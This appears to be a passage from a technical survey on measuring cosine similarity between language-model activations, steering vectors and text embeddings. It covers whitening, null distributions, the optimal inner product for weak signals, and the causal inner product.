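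The choice of preprocessing can change even the sign of the cosine. The toy activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. Centring and standardising leave it at 0.8, because the mean is already zero and both coordinates have the same variance. Removing the top direction, (1, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Whitening moves the four activations to the corners of a square, and the cosine between these two becomes 0.

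After centring, each of the other transformations multiplies the vectors by a matrix A. The cosine of Ax and Ay is the usual cosine formula with xᵀBy in place of the dot product, where B = AᵀA. Choosing a transformation therefore means choosing an inner product B.

| Transformation | B | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | identity | shifted mean | unequal eigenvalues |
| Standardising | inverse coordinate variances, on the diagonal | unequal coordinate variances | correlations between coordinates |
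| Removing top k directions | identity minus the projection onto them | the k largest eigenvalues | inequality among the rest |
| Whitening | Σ⁻¹ | all inequality between eigenvalues | rare extreme values, clusters |

In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel explained why centring and standardising address different problems. Centring corrects for a coordinate that is large but nearly constant, which raises every cosine without affecting which pairs are most similar. Standardising corrects for a coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance, which doesn't change the average cosine but drives the differences between pairs. When they removed the one to five most dominant coordinates from language models, the token pairs that counted as similar changed completely.

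Whitening doesn't make single activations uniform on the sphere. In the earlier example with rare values of ±10, the covariance is already the identity, yet about 98% of pairs have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. Steering vectors are computed from averages over many tokens, which are closer to Gaussian, so whitening them produces a null with standard deviation close to 1/√d, provided the estimate of Σ is accurate.

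Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that multiplying activations by A also multiplies a steering vector by A, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep its predictions the same. Whitening therefore multiplies a steering vector by Σ^(−1/2) and a probe's weights by Σ^(1/2).

An unpenalised probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference fitted to the same data, so the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction after whitening. With the 1/i spectrum and meaningless labels, whitening raises their cosine from 0.52 to 1. For two probes, the whitened dot product w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance of their outputs, so their whitened cosine is the Pearson correlation between their outputs across texts. This correlation comes close to testing for a shared cause, which the raw cosine of the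 weights does not.

### A saturated null

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a model's refusal direction lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", built from average differences between texts with different moral content. The null distribution, which came from random Gaussian directions with the same covariance as the activations, was nearly useless in two of the three models.

| Model | 95th percentile of absolute cosine, raw null | PR at content tokens, raw → standardised | PR at the decision token, raw → standardised |
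|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 1.0 → 39 | 8.6 → 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 1.5 → 89 | 10.3 → 14.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.26 | 43 → 94 | 14.7 → 20.3 |

In Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had an absolute cosine of 0.90. That is 54 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but more than 5% of random directions with the model's covariance have an even higher absolute cosine. Such a null is *saturated*, meaning that almost no result could exceed its threshold. If the covariance is right, the null is correct and the raw cosine has almost no power in this model, so the remedy is to change the inner product rather than the null.

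Qwen can have a participation ratio (PR) of 1.0 even though its largest coordinate has only 59% of the variance, because a principal direction can combine several coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson comments that one dimension carries essentially all the variance in Qwen and Llama. This can be true of a principal direction, but not of a single coordinate, since the largest coordinates have 59% and 32%. Suppose one direction has a share p of the variance and the rest is thinly spread. For Gaussian draws, a 95th percentile of 0.995 then requires p ≈ 0.99, which gives a PR of 1.02. If coordinate 458 makes up 60% of that direction's squared length, its own share of the variance is 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 59%.

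Llama's figures are consistent in the same way. A PR of 1.5 gives p ≈ 0.82 and a predicted 95th percentile of 0.90, which matches the reported value. The top coordinate then makes up about 39% of the direction. This also fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that massive coordinates spike together in nearly fixed ratios. But the direction can involve only a minority of coordinates, because if it involved most of them, they would stay strongly correlated after standardising and the PR could not rise to 39.

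Standardising solves only part of the problem. A PR of 39 to 94 still implies a null standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16, about seven to ten times 1/√d. (If these estimates came from 240 texts, like others in the study, correcting for the sample size would bring this down to between five and nine times.)

Standardising helped even less at the decision token. The study's positive control there was a set of moral directions held out when the subspace was built. In OLMo-3 their projections onto the subspace were 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557, so a low projection for refusal would have been uninformative. Standardising lowered that percentile only to 0.52, because the narrowness comes from correlations between ordinary coordinates.

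In one case, two reasonable corrections led to opposite conclusions. After standardising, the refusal direction in Qwen had a projection of 0.20 onto the moral subspace, compared with 0.10 for control directions, so refusal looked more moral than the controls. Removing the dominant dimensions instead gave 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, so refusal looked less moral. The conclusion changed because the control projections rose while the refusal projection hardly changed. The two corrections also led to opposite conclusions in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can resolve such a case, and recommends changing the prompt format or the token position. In OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate, standardising did not change the conclusion.

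### Nineteen text encoders

A narrower null is useful only if related pairs can still be distinguished from unrelated ones. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this more directly by comparing 19 similarity measures on labelled sentence pairs, using 19 text encoders and seven datasets. The study scored each measure by the Spearman correlation between its values and the labels.

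Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if one coordinate has more than 1% of the variance. Nine were crowded and ten were well spread.

| | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change in cosine's score after removing the top ten directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

The best alternatives to cosine similarity compare the rank order of coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one very large coordinate can't dominate them. Their advantage was the same after scaling every embedding to length 1, so it did not depend on vector length. Training mattered only through the geometry it produced. For example, E5-Mistral was trained for cosine similarity, but its embeddings are crowded together, and the alternatives helped it.

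The top coordinate's share of the variance had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case) and a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlations for PR and IsoScore were only about 0.55, but that doesn't make them worse measures of concentration. When one direction has a large share p, PR is about 1/p², so a gain proportional to p is far from linear in PR. The gap was smaller for rank correlations.

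Removing the ten leading principal directions cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine on crowded encoders by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by 10%. This is good evidence that the leading directions put cosine at a disadvantage, although removing them also removes any other information they encode. In well-spread encoders, cosine got slightly worse without them, so they evidently encoded something useful.

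An average cosine as high as GPT-2's 0.996 requires a shifted mean, so the dominant direction Parupudi attributes it to can't be the whole explanation.

### The best inner product for a weak signal

Smith and colleagues suggest that power is greatest when all the relevant signals are on the same scale. The signals must be relevant because pure noise features also narrow the null distribution but add no power. The following derivation makes this condition precise.

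Let x and y be centred vectors, each with covariance Σ. They are independent if the pair is unrelated, while in a related pair they share a weak signal with covariance Γ, so that E[xyᵀ] = Γ. Each pair's score is xᵀBy for some symmetric matrix B.

1. For unrelated pairs, the score has mean 0 and variance E[xᵀB yyᵀ Bx] = tr(BΣBΣ).
2. For related pairs, its mean is tr(BΓ). Because the signal is weak, its variance is about the same as for unrelated pairs.
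3. The quantity to maximise is therefore tr(BΓ)/√tr(BΣBΣ), the mean score of related pairs in null standard deviations.
4. Put C = Σ^(1/2)BΣ^(1/2) and G = Σ^(−1/2)ΓΣ^(−1/2). The ratio becomes tr(CG)/√tr(C²).
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √tr(G²), and it reaches that value when C is proportional to G. Undoing the substitution gives

B ∝ Σ⁻¹ΓΣ⁻¹.

For Gaussian vectors, xᵀΣ⁻¹ΓΣ⁻¹y is also the leading term of the log-likelihood ratio between related and unrelated pairs, so no other kind of score does better when the signal is weak enough. (The derivation is for dot products. Dividing by the transformed lengths changes little if those lengths are nearly constant.)

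If Γ is proportional to Σ, the signal makes up the same share of the variance in every direction, and the best B is Σ⁻¹, which corresponds to whitening. If Γ is proportional to Σ², the signal is more concentrated in the leading directions than the total variance is, and the best B is the identity, which gives the raw dot product. For a pure noise feature, Γ is zero and so is the best weight, whereas whitening would give it as much weight as any other feature.

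The next table uses the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions. Each entry is the ratio from step 3 as a percentage of the best possible value. *Half-whitening* divides each principal component by the fourth root of its variance, so that B = Σ^(−1/2).

| Shared signal Γ | Raw | Half-whitened | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Σ² | 100% | 73% | 18% |
| Proportional to Σ^1.5 | 73% | 100% | 71% |
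| Proportional to Σ | 18% | 71% | 100% |
| Equal in all directions | 4% | 42% | 87% |

Whitening improves the ratio by a factor of √(d/PR) = 5.4 when Γ is proportional to Σ, and worsens it by the same factor when Γ is proportional to Σ². This lends some support to Reblitz-Richardson's warning that standardising can flatten real signal along with artefacts. Half-whitening is a reasonable hedge when Γ is unknown, because it does not do very badly in any of the first three cases.

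Γ can be estimated from many concepts, each with two vectors built from separate texts and centred across concepts. The product of the two vectors' components along principal direction i, averaged across concepts, gives an estimate gᵢ of the shared signal in that direction. If the vectors have variance λᵢ in that direction, the best weight is gᵢ/λᵢ², ignoring correlation between directions. With only a hundred or so concepts, the individual gᵢ would be noisy, so it would be safer to fit a single power, Γ ∝ Σᵃ, and use B = Σ^(a−2). Removing leading directions helped some text encoders and slightly harmed others, which suggests that the right power differs between models.

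### Inverting an estimated covariance

Whitening divides each principal component by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it most amplifies the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate.

With no more texts than coordinates, whitening a sample by its own covariance destroys all the information in it. Suppose n centred activations are linearly independent apart from adding up to zero. Whitening them, leaving out the zero eigenvalues, makes their matrix of dot products proportional to the identity minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Every squared length is then proportional to 1 − 1/n and every dot product to −1/n, so every pair has a cosine of exactly

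−1/(n − 1).

For 240 texts this is −0.004, whatever the texts are about. Two steering vectors built from separate groups of those texts would have a cosine of exactly zero, even if both were for the same concept. Whitening is therefore not a remedy for OLMo-3's decision token unless the sample is much larger than 240 texts.

The error from whitening with an estimated covariance is easy to calculate when there are more texts than coordinates. Let S be the covariance estimated from n independent Gaussian activations, and suppose we whiten new vectors with S^(−1/2).

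1. The covariance of the whitened vectors is S^(−1/2)ΣS^(−1/2). It has the same eigenvalues as W⁻¹, where W is the sample covariance of n isotropic vectors, so the result doesn't depend on Σ.
2. Put q = d/n. For large d, random matrix theory gives 1/(1 − q) for the average eigenvalue of W⁻¹ and 1/(1 − q)³ for the average squared eigenvalue.
3. PR is d times the square of the first average divided by the second, which is d(1 − d/n).

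| Texts used to estimate Σ (d = 4096) | PR after whitening | Null SD |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 741 | 0.037 |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | 0.022 |
| 40,960 | 3,686 | 0.016 |
| Exact Σ | 4,096 | 0.016 |

With twice as many texts as coordinates, the null is therefore about 40% wider than if Σ were known, and with ten times as many it is almost as narrow as if Σ were known. When Γ is proportional to Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio from step 3 of the earlier derivation falls by the same factor as the null widens. Heavy-tailed activations or several tokens from one text would raise the number required. Testing whether the whitening worked also requires new texts, because the sample used to compute S always looks perfectly white after whitening with S.

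The usual safeguard is to whiten with (S + kI)^(−1/2), which limits how much directions with variance well below k are amplified. For the 1/i spectrum with an accurate covariance and k = 0.01, the variance of the 100th direction, this gives a PR of 634 and a null standard deviation of 0.040, compared with 0.171 for raw vectors and 0.032 for fully whitened ones. It also limits the harm if the lowest-variance directions contain no signal.

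### Does training single out an inner product?

So far the choice of B has depended on which signal a researcher wants to detect. A more fundamental objection to the raw cosine is that training may not determine it. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Multiplying the second coordinate of every user embedding by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every item embedding by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. But it moves two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98.

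This freedom to rescale depends on how training penalises large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings, any rescaling gives an equally good solution. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one such solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the most meaningful. Their remedies include training for cosine similarity directly and standardising the data before training.

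*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, and that the coordinates can't be rescaled arbitrarily if embeddings have length 1 throughout training. Bouhsine concedes that scaling them to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the angles. The proof has a gap, because if every item is at (±1, ±1)/√2, multiplying the squared coordinates by 1.5 and 0.5 keeps every length at 1 but changes a cosine of 0 to 0.5. No such rescaling exists for a large and varied set of items, so the conclusion should hold in practice. It applies to many retrieval embeddings, but not to the internal activations of a language model, which are not trained for cosine similarity. A well-defined cosine may also still be a poor measure of similarity, as with the E5-Mistral encoder, whose embeddings are crowded together.

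Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about language models. A model scores each next word y by the dot product of a context vector λ and an *unembedding* vector γ(y). Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A^(−T)λ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so training provides no basis for preferring the ordinary dot product to any other inner product.

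In an actual model, the architecture limits this freedom. Most language models normalise the last activation and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If the unembedding has its own weights, the gain can absorb any rescaling of coordinates, as in the recommender models, so cosines between vectors read after the gain are arbitrary in this sense. The gain cannot absorb a general matrix A, because it only scales each coordinate separately.

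Yao and colleagues describe a larger freedom inside attention, where a model compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product. In standard attention, any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys, so two models can compute the same function with different cosines between their keys. A method that discards stored tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys could then discard different tokens in each model. Most of the activations discussed so far come from the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds. The change to queries and keys doesn't alter the residual stream, so this particular objection doesn't apply to cosines between those activations.

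### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose using a *causal inner product*, which makes the unembedding directions of every pair of *causally separable* concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word can be English or French whether it refers to a man or a woman. To find such an inner product, they assume that the values of causally separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary.

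Let the columns of G be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length 1 under the unknown inner product M.

1. The concepts are perpendicular under M, so GᵀMG = I. Hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The vector that measures concept k in a word is M times the k-th column of G. Together these vectors form MG = G^(−T).
3. By assumption the measurements are uncorrelated across words, so G⁻¹Cov(γ)G^(−T) is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
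4. Inverting gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

The d numbers in D remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. They acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. By step 3, this choice amounts to assuming that every concept has the same variance across the vocabulary.

The result is whitening with the covariance of the unembedding vectors rather than that of the activations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) writes it in that form and uses it to examine how separable concepts are across languages. Context vectors transform by A^(−T), so their inner product uses the covariance itself instead of its inverse. For two steering vectors λ₁ and λ₂ at the last layer, it is λ₁ᵀCov(γ)λ₂. Adding λ₁ to a context vector changes the score of word y by λ₁ᵀγ(y), so the causal cosine of two steering vectors is the Pearson correlation, over the whole vocabulary,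 between the changes they make to the word scores. This measure doesn't require inverting an uncertain covariance or depend on the arbitrary matrix A, but it counts rare words as heavily as common ones.

The main criticism concerns the evidence for this geometry. A follow-up paper by Park's group found that related concepts form regular shapes and that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such results are trivially true in high dimensions. They found the same shapes with categories made of random words and with random, untrained unembeddings after whitening. This criticism does not refute Park and colleagues' original definition, but near-zero cosines no longer count as support for it. In a whitened space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between unrelated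 directions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so almost any two concepts would look separable.

Concepts that are *not* separable are a harder test, because their cosines should be far from zero. Park and colleagues give the example of English-to-French and English-to-Russian. If both directions subtract the same English words, the shared baseline alone would give a cosine of about 1/2, even with random unembeddings, so the test would have to use different English words for each direction.
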